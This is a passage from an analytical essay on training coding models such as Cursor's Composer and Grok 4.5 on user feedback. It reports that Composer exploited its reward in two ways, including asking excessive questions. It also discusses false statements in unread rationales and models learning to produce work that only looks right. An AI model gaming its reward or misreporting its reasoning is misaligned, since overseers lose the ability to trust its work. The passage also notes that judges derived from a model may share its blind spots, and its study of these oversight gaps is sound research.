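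Flaws survive longer without inspection, although the lack of inspection doesn't create them. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide some protection, because people trying to get things done are less forgiving than a simulated test, and each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is reasonable for failures that users notice or that change a number the company tracks. Composer's excessive questions did both, or would have before long. But when nobody reads a rationale, users don't notice a false statement in it, and the statement doesn't change any number the company tracks.

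The DeepMind researchers anticipated this problem when discussing models that influence the feedback they receive. They warned that developers who fix bad behaviour as they find it may correct the most noticeable cases and miss subtler ones.

Automatic judges can cover more of the records, but they may share the model's faults. In the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) described reward models and judges that Cursor derives from Composer 2.5 to help train later models. If Composer 2.5 tends to miss errors that were ignored, a judge derived from it might miss them too.

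Robinson also described how Cursor uses negative feedback. Users can give a response a thumbs-down and explain why, and Cursor sorts these complaints to find weaknesses to address in later versions. It uses the feedback to design new tests and harder training tasks. A training loop that keeps only successes would discard this information.

### Other training data and new base models

User feedback is only part of what these models learn from. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor then trained it on a large dataset of mostly code and used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. With this much other data, errors from user records should have less influence than in a loop that trains on little else.

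Cursor and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, jointly trained a later model, Grok 4.5. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of which record how users interact with code and software tools. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 Undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on Coding Agent Pricing* adds that the companies mixed in science and engineering tasks, research papers and other material. If the records include sessions regardless of how they ended, training on them is ordinary imitation, and the odds formula doesn't apply. The model could still learn an earlier model's mistakes, but the selection would not favour any particular kind of mistake.

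Restarting from a base model also interrupts the loop. Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights as Composer 2, so it didn't directly inherit faults from Composer 2's weights. But old faults can return through records that the earlier model helped produce, as in the laboratory loops that restart. Cursor used a larger base for Grok 4.7 than for Grok 4.6, which might help the newer model avoid some old mistakes, but a more capable model can also find more ways to exploit a flawed reward.

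Between major releases, the loop can run for months without a restart. At five hours per cycle, Cursor could update Composer 144 times in a month. Each update is probably closer to one step of RLVR than to a full round of STaR, so the updates don't amount to 144 rounds of expert iteration. Still, experiments that stop after three to five rounds provide little evidence about a process that can continue this long.

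### What developers have measured

Cursor measured how often users accepted suggestions, kept edits and complained, and it found two ways Composer exploited the reward. These findings are direct evidence that training on user responses can improve a product by the developer's own measures but can also teach unwanted behaviour. Nobody outside Cursor has confirmed its figures.

The effects on flawed reasoning described above are inferences from laboratory experiments and simple calculations. None of the accounts cited here tracks how the share of accepted work that rests on flawed reasoning changes from one deployed model to the next. A higher acceptance rate wouldn't show that this share had fallen, because the rate could rise as reasoning improved or as the model got better at producing work that looked right.
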